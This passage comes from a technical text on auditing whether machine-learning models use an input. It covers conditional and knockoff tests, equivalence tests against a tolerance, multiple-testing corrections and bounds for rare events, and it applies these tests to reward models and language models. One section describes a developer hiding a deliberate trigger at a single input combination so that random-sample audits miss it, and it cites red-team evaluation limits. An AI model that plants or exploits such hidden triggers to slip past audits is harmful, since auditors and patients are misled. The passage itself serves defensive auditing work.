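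A "distilled" version retrains once per input to predict the outcome from the other inputs, then tests whether that input explains the part they don't predict. This is fast, but it can miss an effect that depends on another input.

A conditional permutation test reorders an input's observed values instead of drawing new ones, and is more likely to select orders in which those values are plausible given the other inputs. It would almost never select an order that gives a child a pensioner's blood pressure. Like drawing new values, this method requires the input's conditional distribution given the other inputs.

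*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) uses knockoffs as replacement values. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of all the inputs, made without using the outcome. Swapping any input with its copy leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and copies unchanged. The paper's measure, the conditional predictive impact, is the average rise in loss when a knockoff replaces the real input. It works with any model, loss function and valid method of making knockoffs. Chamma and colleagues warn that even slightly wrong knockoffs can cause large errors. In their benchmark, a knockoff version controlled the type I error rate but had low power.

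All these guarantees depend on how well the analyst can imitate the inputs. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a property called double robustness, which gives some protection. If an input is irrelevant to the outcome given the others, its measured importance tends to zero when either the replacement values approach the correct distribution or the network stops responding to the input as its training data grow. Refitting without the input lacks this protection, because the errors of two separately trained models have to cancel. In a linear model with normal inputs, ten times as much training data reduces the average error for an irrelevant input by a factor of 100 with conditional replacement and by a factor of 10 with refitting.

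Double robustness is of limited help to an auditor. The condition on the network assumes that the network ignores irrelevant inputs, which is what the auditor wants to find out. If the condition on the replacement values holds, importance tends to zero even when the network relies heavily on the input.

The same paper gives a bound for tests that compare each case's loss before and after replacement, such as the sign test. The type I error rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of the replacement values. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The distributions cover all the test cases jointly, so small errors accumulate. If every replacement value is normal but its estimated mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the distance is 0.04 for one case and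 0.68 for 400. The bound at the 5% level is then 73%. The actual error rate may be far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Semi-knockoffs remove the need for held-out data. For each case, the analyst predicts the input's value twice, once from the other inputs and once from those inputs and the outcome, then adds a shuffled residual to each prediction to make two replacement values. If the input is irrelevant, knowing the outcome does not improve the prediction, so neither replacement should give a systematically lower loss. If it is relevant, the replacement that uses the outcome tends to be closer to the real value and to give a lower loss. A paired test on the two losses detects this difference.

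Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial prove that the p-values are valid for any trained model and any number of cases if the analyst knows the two averages that the predictions estimate. If the analyst has to estimate these averages, they prove that the two sets of losses become similar as data accumulate, but they only conjecture that the sign of each difference is reliable enough for the test. In simulations with 300 cases and 50 inputs, their method controlled the type I error rate and was more powerful than the holdout randomisation test, which has to set data aside.

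### Why every conditional test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. Suppose the other inputs are continuous, and a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which the outcome is independent of the tested input given the others. Then the test also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which this independence fails, so it has no more power than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. This holds for any number of cases, even if all the values lie within a known range.

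The difficulty arises because continuous values almost never repeat. To see whether blood pressure matters given age, we would ideally compare people of exactly the same age, but no two people in a dataset share an age measured to unlimited precision. In principle, the distant decimal places of age could even encode each person's blood pressure. Blood pressure would then add nothing once age was known, but no practical test could distinguish these data from data without the encoding.

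The theorem does not apply if the other inputs take only a few values. The analyst can then run an ordinary permutation test within each group of matching cases and combine the results. It also does not apply if the analyst knows the distribution of the tested input given the others, which is why conditional randomisation tests are possible. In practice, the methods above rely on assumptions about the inputs instead, such as equally spread residuals or a Gaussian copula. This is often reasonable, because records of inputs without outcomes tend to be plentiful, and the relationships among inputs may be simpler than their relationship to the outcome.

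Shah and Peters offer a different test, which does not use the audited network. The analyst predicts both the tested input and the outcome from the other inputs, then tests whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The test mainly requires the product of the two mean squared prediction errors, measured against the true averages, to shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, the product should be well below 0.0001, so two errors somewhat below 0.01 would be enough. The test can miss effects that leave the residuals uncorrelated, such as a U-shaped effect.

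None of this limits tests of model use, because an auditor can give a network the same patient twice with different blood pressures.

### Detecting extrapolation

An analyst may want to know whether free shuffling has caused extrapolation before paying for a conditional method. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for this in random forests. Each tree in a forest sorts cases into groups called leaves and predicts from the training cases in the same leaf. If those training cases are far from the case in question, the forest is extrapolating. The test has four steps:

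1. Before training, add a column of random numbers that is independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle the tested input, and measure each altered case's average distance to the training cases that share its leaves.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column.
4. Use a permutation test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average.

In a simulation with 500 cases and eight inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, those two had p-values of about 0.0001. The independent inputs had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also detected two inputs that were the coordinates of points on a circle, which a correlation check would have missed. It loses power with many inputs, because the distances between cases become too similar. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining the inputs into a few summary variables first.

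The method does not work for neural networks because they have no leaves and do not predict from an identifiable set of training cases. An auditor also can't add a random column to a network that somebody else has already trained. Fitting a forest to the same data would only show where the forest extrapolates.

The auditor can measure how far each altered case lies from the nearest training case, and compare this with the distances for real held-out cases. Borgonovo and colleagues also compare the spread of predictions before and after shuffling. Predictions far outside the usual range are a warning that the altered cases may be unrealistic. Such predictions are harder to spot when the output is a probability, which always stays between 0 and 1, so the auditor should look at the sum that enters the final logistic function if it is available.

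### Whether free shuffling misleads an auditor

Hooker and Mentch conclude that analysts should stop using free shuffling on the original model when inputs depend on each other. For a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, they found that temperature ranked high under free shuffling but low when they shuffled its column and trained a new forest. They warn that the high rank could mislead someone choosing inputs for a later analysis. But a new forest can recover much of the same information from related columns such as season, so the low rank does not show that the original forest made little use of temperature.

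Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider underestimation just as serious as extrapolation. They study a model that outputs $\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2+\beta_3X_3$, where each input has variance 1, the first two have correlation $\rho$, and the third is independent. Under conditional replacement, half the mean squared change in output for $X_1$ is

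$$\beta_1^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

An input's conditional importance tends to zero as its correlation with another input approaches 1, whatever its weight. Suppose three inputs have weights of 1, 1 and 0.2, and the first two have a correlation of 0.99. Their conditional importance is 0.02 each, while the third input's is 0.04, so the input with a fifth of the weight appears twice as important. Chamma and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical inputs both have a conditional importance of zero, and they suggest removing such duplicates beforehand or testing groups of inputs.

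The same problem could lead an auditor to conclude that the network barely uses the hospital flag. In the made-up network, reversing the flag changes the predicted risk of an average-age patient by 0.34. Suppose the network also receives the make of the scanner and similar details, which together identify each patient's hospital with 99% certainty. A flag drawn from its conditional distribution given those details then differs from the real one in only 2% of cases, so the average change in risk is about 0.007, below the tolerance of 0.02 used earlier.

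Free shuffling does not have this weakness if the auditor measures changes in output, because the mean squared change is zero only when the model does not use the input. That is a strong argument for using it to test whether the model depends on the input at all, but a weaker one for using it to measure how much. For the network at the start of this section, which responds to $X_2$ only when the two blood tests differ by more than 1, the mean squared change is 0.56. For the earlier network that gives each test a weight of 0.5, it is 0.50. The scores are similar even though the first network responds to $X_2$ in about one patient in 640 and the second responds to it in every patient.

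Zhu and Apley's own measure avoids large changes to the input. They divide the input's range into intervals with boundaries $z_0,z_1,\dots,z_K$. For the $n_k$ cases whose value lies in interval $k$, they move the input to each end of the interval and record the difference in output. Averaging these differences within each interval and adding them up gives a curve:

$$\hat g_j(x)=\sum_{k\,\le\,k(x)}\ \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\ \text{in interval}\ k}\bigl[f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\bigr]$$

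Here $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. The variance of the curve over the cases measures the input's importance. Another version adds up the differences along many separate paths, so effects in opposite directions do not cancel.

The measure is 0.25 for each input of the network with two weights of 0.5, however strongly the inputs are correlated, and close to zero for the network that responds only to unusual combinations. In the ten-input test case, Borgonovo and colleagues found that a related index based on slopes gave inputs 1 and 2 the same importance as inputs 3 to 5, in line with their coefficients. But another index built from the same small steps ranked the inputs wrongly, and its values depended on the choice of intervals. Small steps can also miss a sudden jump in the output away from the observed cases, and a yes-or-no flag cannot be changed by a small step.

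The choice between free shuffling and a conditional test should again depend on the audit's question. Free shuffling will give false positives to a scientist studying which inputs are related to the outcome, but an auditor checking that a network doesn't use a banned input should not accept a non-significant conditional test as evidence of compliance. A network may behave differently on unrealistic inputs than it does in deployment.

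The auditor can often avoid the dispute for the hospital flag by reversing only that flag in each real patient's record. Most patients could have gone to the other hospital, so the altered cases are realistic even if the records contain few like them. If hospital B does not treat children, the auditor can report the results for children separately.

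## What significant and non-significant results establish

The result of a significance test depends on the number of cases as well as on the network, no matter how an auditor alters the inputs. Suppose reversing the hospital flag raises the predicted risk by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across patients. Changes this small would rarely affect anyone's treatment. With 100 patients, the standard error is 0.01/√100 = 0.001, so $t$ is 1 and the p-value is 0.32. With the same network and 10,000 patients, the standard error is 0.0001, so $t$ is 10 and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

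Unless the average effect is exactly zero, $t$ grows with the square root of the number of cases. A trained network responds at least slightly to nearly every input, so a large enough sample will make almost any input significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials and notes that with this many, even an effect far too small to matter will be significant.

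The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that an input has no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. The auditor with 100 patients would make the same mistake by concluding that the input has no effect.

Reporting the effect with its confidence interval helps with both problems. In the 19-input simulation by Giesecke and colleagues, with 500,000 test cases, irrelevant input 13 had a p-value of 0.88. An input with a large effect could have the same p-value in a sample of 20, so the p-value alone doesn't show that the effect is small. The 99% confidence interval for the change in median squared error when input 13 is masked was −0.000003 to 0.000001, compared with 0.082 to 0.086 for the weakest relevant input. The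 first interval shows that the median effect is negligible, although a median can miss an input that matters only in a minority of cases.

### Testing against a tolerance

The auditor still has to decide how small an effect must be to be acceptable. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. But an auditor with a sample can use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is smaller than a tolerance. Drug researchers developed this kind of test to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the tolerance, so a small sample makes it harder to clear the model.

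The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing any results, set the tolerance $\tau$.
2. Reverse the flag for each patient, and compute the average change in output, $\bar d$, and its standard error, $SE$.
3. Compute

$$t_L=\frac{\bar d+\tau}{SE},\qquad t_U=\frac{\bar d-\tau}{SE}$$

4. With a large sample, conclude at the 5% level that the average effect is within the tolerance if $t_L$ is above 1.645 and $t_U$ is below −1.645.

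Suppose the tolerance is 0.02, and the average change across 400 patients is 0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.005, so $t_L$ is 5.2 and $t_U$ is −2.8. The larger of the two p-values, 0.003, is the p-value of the whole test, so the auditor can conclude that the average effect is within the tolerance. An ordinary test of the same data would give p = 0.23, which supports no conclusion.

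Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. Here that interval runs from −0.002 to 0.014. They recommend reporting the interval alongside the tolerance. Readers who would have chosen a different tolerance can then check whether the conclusion still holds.

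An effect can be within the tolerance whether or not it differs significantly from zero. Four made-up networks illustrate the possible combinations, again with a tolerance of 0.02:

| Average change | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero (5% level) | Shown to be within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.005 | −0.002 to 0.014 | no | yes |
| 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.008 to 0.012 | yes | yes |
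| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.022 to 0.038 | yes | no |
| 0.006 | 0.015 | −0.019 to 0.031 | no | no |

The 0.030 network breaches the tolerance, because its whole interval lies above 0.02. The network in the last row might or might not comply, and only data from more patients can settle it. An interval from 0.012 to 0.028 would also leave compliance uncertain, even though the effect would be significantly different from zero.

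Increases and decreases can cancel in the average. In the worked example, the standard deviation of 0.10 implies an average absolute change of about 0.08 if the changes are roughly normal, which is four times the tolerance. An auditor who cares about individual patients should test the absolute change. It can't be negative, so one test against the upper tolerance is enough. If it averages 0.015 across 400 patients with a standard deviation of 0.04, then $t$ = (0.015 − 0.02)/0.002 = −2.5 and p = 0.006. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.018.

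The tolerance should depend on how a change would affect people. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, where patients rate their pain on a 100 mm line. Researchers treat 9 mm as the smallest important difference because at that point patients begin to say they feel slightly better rather than the same. An auditor could similarly ask doctors how large a change in predicted risk would alter their treatment.

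When nothing of this kind is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study can reliably detect. That is a bad rule for an audit, because a developer who supplied fewer cases would get a wider tolerance.

Researchers can also calibrate the tolerance on known cases. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), which studies coordination between two outputs of a network, set its tolerance at 2%. Controls whose true effect was zero had upper limits of at most 1.44%, and the weakest mechanism the researchers treated as real had an effect of 5.93%. A tolerance chosen this way separates real effects from noise, but it doesn't show that effects below it are harmless.

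Without an agreed tolerance, the auditor can report the smallest one the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. In the worked example, that is 0.006 + 1.645 × 0.005 = 0.014.

### Planning the number of cases

An equivalence test needs enough cases to have a fair chance of clearing a harmless model. If the true average effect is zero, the number of patients required for power $1-\beta$ is about

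$$N\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_{\beta/2})^2\,s^2}{\tau^2}$$

$s$ is the standard deviation of the changes, and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a 5% test with 90% power, both $z$ values are 1.645. With $s$ = 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.02, the auditor needs about 270 patients, and halving the tolerance raises this to about 1,080. If the true average effect is 0.005 instead of zero, the auditor needs about 380 patients at the original tolerance.

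Knopov and Shvai report that one of their own studies was too small to establish that two training methods performed equivalently. With two training runs per method, the average AUCs differed by less than 0.006, within the tolerance of 0.01, but the equivalence test was not significant (p = 0.33). They later calculated that a study of this size had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, 80% power would have required 12 runs each. The relevant sample size for comparing training methods is the number of runs, but an auditor testing one fixed network needs more cases instead.

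For a one-sided sign test at the 5% level, such as AICO, the required sample depends on the share $s_+$ of cases in which masking the input raises the loss. For 90% power,

$$N\approx\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{4\,(s_+-0.5)^2}$$

This gives about 860 cases if 55% of the effects are positive, and about 21,400 if 51% are. Giesecke and colleagues write that on the order of 10,000 cases are enough even when the share is only slightly above one half. That is about right for 51%, but a share of 50.1% would need 2.1 million. With 860 cases, the test would detect an input with a share of 51% only about one time in seven, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the network ignores such an input.

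Giesecke and colleagues suggest estimating the share from a pilot sample. If 58 of 100 effects in the pilot are positive, the formula gives about 335 cases, but the pilot share may be too high by chance, which would make the planned sample too small. Knopov and Shvai found that equivalence studies planned with the variance from a pilot were also often too small, and that using an upper confidence limit for the variance greatly reduced the problem. For the sign test, a cautious plan would use a lower limit for the share. The one-sided 80% limit is about 54%, which raises the sample to about 1,400 cases.

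### Testing many inputs

If an auditor tests 50 inputs at the 5% level and the null hypothesis is true for all of them, the expected number of false alarms is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. A shuffle test can't give a false alarm for an input that a fixed network ignores, so in shuffle tests the problem arises only for inputs that the network uses without benefit. It also arises in refit tests.

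The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/50 = 0.001. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests depend on each other. Since $B$ shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(1 + $B$), the auditor needs at least 999 shuffles per input. With 999, an input is significant only if its real statistic exceeds every shuffled one, while with 9,999, up to nine shuffled statistics can equal or exceed it.

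The correction also reduces power. With 860 cases and a share of 55%, the power of the sign test falls from 90% at the 5% level to 43% at the 0.1% level. Restoring 90% power takes about 1,910 cases.

A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the inputs flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

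$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{r}{m}\,q$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to limit the expected share of false positives among the flagged inputs to a chosen level $q$, often 0.05. With $m$ inputs, it finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $rq/m$, then flags the inputs with the $r$ smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0020, 0.0035 and 0.0048, and the others are all above 0.05. At the 0.05 level, the Bonferroni correction flags the two inputs with p-values below 0.05/50 = 0.001, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags all five, because 0.0048 is below 5/50 × 0.05 = 0.005.

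The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version holds under any kind of dependence, but for 50 tests it divides every threshold by about 4.5 and would flag none of the five.

Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate in exploratory work, and the chance of any false positive when confirming a claim. Neither correction fixes p-values or scores that rest on wrong assumptions. In ten runs of the 19-input simulation, Giesecke and colleagues tried a knockoff method that aims to control the false discovery rate and assumes normally distributed inputs. Several inputs were not normally distributed, and 21 of the method's 141 selections (15%) were irrelevant inputs.

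An auditor checking whether a network uses a banned input should name that input in advance and test it separately at the 5% level. Testing it along with 49 others and correcting for all 50 would make its use easier to miss.

An auditor who clears a model only if equivalence tests show that all 50 inputs are within their tolerances doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. If any input exceeds its tolerance, it has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the model has at most a 5% chance of passing all 50. But a harmless model could easily fail. If each test has 90% power and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. The auditor therefore needs a larger sample than for a single input.

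### Inputs that can replace each other

Earlier examples showed that conditional and refit tests can make each of two similar inputs seem dispensable. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) address this in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* by testing such inputs as a group. In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles each case's values for the group as a unit, which preserves the relationships within the group.

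In the earlier example with two blood tests, conditionally replacing either test alone causes a mean squared change in the output of 0.049. Replacing both together raises this to 1.95, about 40 times as much.

Masking with a fixed value avoids this weakness. When Giesecke and colleagues made an irrelevant input an exact copy of a relevant one, AICO flagged both and gave them identical scores.

Chamma and colleagues tested the group method on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 50 inputs. The inputs formed ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and five of the groups affected the outcome. With deep networks, conditional shuffling of whole groups kept the type I error rate at 5%. Free shuffling raised the rate above 5% when the groups were strongly correlated with each other. As with single inputs, the falsely flagged groups did not affect the outcome, but the network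 may still have used them.

They also predicted the ages of the UK Biobank volunteers again, testing groups of brain measurements and social information. Lifestyle and education were significant even after accounting for the brain measurements. Retraining without the non-significant groups did not visibly reduce accuracy, which is what a developer who wants fewer inputs needs to know.

Grouping can also reduce the number of tests needed when there are many inputs. Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, arrange inputs in a tree. For health records, diseases of the oesophagus form one branch, inflammation of the oesophagus is a smaller branch within it, and individual diagnoses are at the ends. The analyst tests a group first and tests its members only if the group is significant, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg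 procedure among the members. If no member is significant, the analyst reports the group.

One application, predicting asthma flare-ups, involved 8,740 hypotheses. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below 0.000006, and a shuffle test would need about 175,000 shuffles per input to reach them. But within a group of five diagnoses, a p-value of 0.01 is always enough. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) uses the same approach for inputs recorded over time, testing whether an input matters at all before testing whether a particular time window or the order of the values matters.

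The tree method assumes that a group is significant whenever one of its members is, but this assumption can be false. Suppose a network outputs $0.5X_1-0.5X_2$ for the same two blood tests. Freely shuffling one test changes the output by a mean square of 0.50, but shuffling the two together changes it by only 0.05 because their effects largely cancel. An analyst who stops at a non-significant group could therefore miss both inputs. If a particular input is banned, the auditor should test it directly, regardless of the result for its group.

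A significant result for a group of inputs also doesn't show which of them the network uses. If the auditor replaces the hospital flag and the scanner's make together and the output changes, the network may be using only the scanner's make.

### When the output never changes in the sample

Some networks may respond to an input only in rare cases. Suppose the auditor draws $n$ patients at random, runs each through the network with the flag set both ways, and finds no pair of outputs that differ. If the flag affects a share $p$ of all patients, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit for the share:

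$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the 3,000 pairs differs, the flag could still affect up to 0.1% of patients, or 1,000 people in a health system that scores a million patients a year. If one pair differs, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, applies the exact formula to a check that produced no false alarms in 20 trials. The upper limit on the false alarm rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance the researchers had set beforehand. They conclude that the rate is within the tolerance, not that it is zero.

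*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) generated tool failures at known rates, so failures were known to be possible. At a rate of one in 1,000, a set of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures. All 30 such sets contained none, which reflected the small number of trials rather than any change in the model.

Observing no events is more informative when the event would otherwise be common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that gives harmful answers at some rate with one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1%, the worse model is 0.07 times as likely as the better one to give no harmful answers on 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so seeing no harmful answers barely distinguishes the two models.

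Kaur also notes that more sensitive scoring can make a rare event common enough to detect. An auditor of the hospital flag should record the predicted risk to full precision, not just the treatment decision, because a flag that changes one decision in 10,000 may slightly shift every patient's predicted risk.

The limit of 3/$n$ holds only if the pairs are independent and the sample represents the patients of interest. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the same rule for drug trials, also advises asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm and how long they followed the patients.

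Random sampling cannot rule out an exception that someone built in deliberately. Suppose a developer makes the network respond to the flag only at one exact combination of age and blood test results, which occurs in one patient in a million. A random sample of 3,000 patients would miss it with a probability of 99.7%. If the combination never occurs naturally, no sample of real patients will reveal it, but anyone who knows it can still enter it. The upper limit applies only to how often ordinary patients trigger the exception, so someone using it deliberately could trigger it more often.

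A targeted search can provide much stronger evidence. In an illustrative calculation by Kaur, a search succeeds against 90% of harmful models and 10% of harmless ones. One failed search then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers in the 0.1% example. This holds only if the search is good at finding the kind of exception the developer built.

### What an audit report should state

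*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends stating the goal of an analysis in detail before starting it. Others can judge or repeat an audit if the report gives:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the question concerns this model, the training procedure or the outcome;
- the source and dates of the cases, how the auditor chose them, whether the model trained on any of them, and how many are independent;
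- the input or group under test, its replacement values, and which other inputs changed with it;
- the measure, such as the average absolute change in predicted risk, and the null hypothesis;
- the tolerance, the reason for it, and when the auditor set it;
- the estimated effect with its interval, including when the result is not significant;
- the number of shuffles or resamples, the formula for the p-value, and the code and random seed;
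- every input, subgroup and measure that the auditor tested, including those left out of the conclusions, and any correction for multiple testing;
- the smallest effect that the test had a good chance of detecting, or the upper limit if no output changed.

The replacement values and the cases need particular care because an importance score applies only to a given masking scheme and group of cases, as Giesecke and colleagues point out. For the absolute change in the earlier example, the main finding could read: "We reversed only the hospital flag for 400 patients drawn at random from the 2025 admissions. The predicted risk changed by 0.015 on average, with a 95% upper limit of 0.018. We set the tolerance at 0.02 before querying the model."

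## Applying the tests to language models, safety classifiers and reward models

The hospital flag is one column, so an auditor can reverse it without changing the rest of the record. An X-ray image has no such column, but a marker at the edge or the contrast of the whole picture may reveal the hospital. A language model receives tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some audits also examine a model's activations, the values its hidden nodes take while it processes a case. A large model has thousands of activations in every layer, and most have no known meaning.

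The earlier tests still run on images and text, but the results mean little. Testing every pixel of a 1,000 × 1,000 image takes a million tests, and replacing one pixel hardly changes the output because its neighbours carry almost the same information. Shuffling the fifth word across messages mostly produces nonsense. The auditor therefore tests an attribute, such as a response's length or the presence of a hospital marker in an image. This requires a way to measure the attribute and a way to change it alone, both of which a table already provides.

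### Defining an attribute

Some attributes of text are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures a response's style by counting its characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. To change a group term, the auditor can write a list of swaps, such as "he" for "she". There is no formula for tone or helpfulness, so a person or another language model has to judge them.

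In an image, the auditor can paste in a hospital marker or paint over it. For activations, researchers often reduce an attribute to a direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, average the activations for texts with the attribute, subtract the average for texts without it, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction $p$, they remove the attribute from an activation vector $h$ by computing

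$$h_{\text{null}}=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

This is a kind of masking, with the same weakness as masking one of two correlated inputs. If long responses in the sample are also more formal, the direction will capture some formality as well as length.

Finding an attribute in the activations does not prove that the output depends on it. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, warns that common methods may pick up statistical regularities that the network does not use. Removing the attribute's direction from the activations and measuring the change in output gives better evidence.

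### Rewriting a text twice

The simplest way to study a text attribute is to compare the model's average output for texts that have it with the average for texts that don't. This mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of anything that tends to accompany it. For example, if negative film reviews tend to contain more typing errors, the measured effect of negative sentiment includes the effect of those errors.

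Auditors can instead ask a language model to rewrite each text so that only the attribute changes, then compare the outputs in pairs. But rewriters change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when told to change nothing else. They studied reward models, which score a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and which developers use to train language models. Writing $R$ for the score and $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite that gives the attribute the value $w$, the single-rewrite estimate for a response that has the attribute is

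$$R(x,y)-R(x,\text{Re}(y,0))$$

Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the attribute, and to compare the two rewrites:

$$R\bigl(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R(x,\text{Re}(y,0))$$

Both texts have now passed through the rewriter, so a habit such as correcting errors affects both and cancels.

To test this, Reber and colleagues inserted typos only into film reviews that started with a vowel, an attribute that should not matter. One such review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the second rewrite. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the data set, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

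The proof that this works needs two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the attribute, without interaction. The first assumption may fail when the attribute is length. A rewriter shortens a response by cutting material, but to lengthen one it has to invent material, which may be wrong. The difference in score between the two rewrites then reflects accuracy as well as length.

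An auditor can catch some of these failures by measuring the attribute and a few others, such as errors and reading level, before and after each rewrite. Reber and colleagues also compare scores for the originals with scores for the second rewrites. If the scores shift, the rewriter changed something besides the attribute, although those changes may still cancel. For the significance test, the analyst takes one difference per original text and tests the average as before.

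### Testing answers that vary at random

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. A language model usually draws its answer at random, so two answers to the same input may differ. An auditor who can read the probabilities of the possible answers can compare those probabilities directly, but many commercial models return only text.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a permutation test for this situation, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. The null hypothesis is that the original and edited prompts produce the same distribution of answers:

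1. Draw $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the edited one.
2. Convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model that tends to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original answers, $P_0$, and between each original answer and each answer to the edited prompt, $P_1$.
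4. Measure how far the two collections differ by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where $M$ is the average of $P_0$ and $P_1$, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$T=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P_0\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P_1\,\|\,M)$$

5. Pool the $2k$ answers, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and recompute $T$. Repeat this many times, and compute the permutation p-value in the usual way.

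With 20 answers to each prompt, step 3 produces 190 similarities within the original group and 400 between the groups. These similarities are not independent, because each answer appears in many pairs, so step 5 shuffles the answers rather than the similarities. This makes the p-value valid for any number of answers, and the shuffles need no new queries to the model.

### Personas and heart disease

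In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine language models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four other roles to change them: comedian, child, robot from the future, and reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests of medical roles was significant at the 5% level, while five of the eight tests of other roles were. The seven smaller models had about as many significant results for medical roles (7 of 28 tests) as for other roles (6 of 28). Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception among the seven. Like the large models, it had no significant results for medical roles, but it had significant results for three of the four other roles.

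Testing eight roles on each of nine models makes 72 tests. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction when testing many edits, but in their results they judge each p-value separately against the usual cut-offs. Eighteen tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 3.6 expected if no role had any effect. The corrected cut-off is 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. Only two p-values were below 0.001, those for the comedian role in GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, so at most two of the 18 results would remain significant after correction. The pattern in the two large models is more convincing than any one result. If the non-medical roles had no effect and the tests were independent, five or more of the eight would be significant in a given model about once in 65,000 times.

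The divergences are hard to interpret as effect sizes. Giving GPT-4 the doctor role produced a divergence of 0.22, which was not significant. Two finite sets of answers from the same prompt always differ somewhat, so the divergence is above zero even when a role has no effect. An auditor could subtract the average divergence of the random splits to correct for this.

The second case study concerns cardiovascular disease. The prompts describe a patient, for example a 70-year-old smoker with a total cholesterol of 6.7 mmol/L, and ask for recommendations under the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises England's health service. Changing the patient's name should not matter, but a change in cholesterol or diabetes status that moves the patient to another risk level should. For each language model, Rauba and colleagues computed the share of important edits that the test detected and the share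 of harmless ones that it flagged. Phi-3 was the best model if the user would accept 1% of harmless edits being flagged, and Mistral-7B was the best at 5%.

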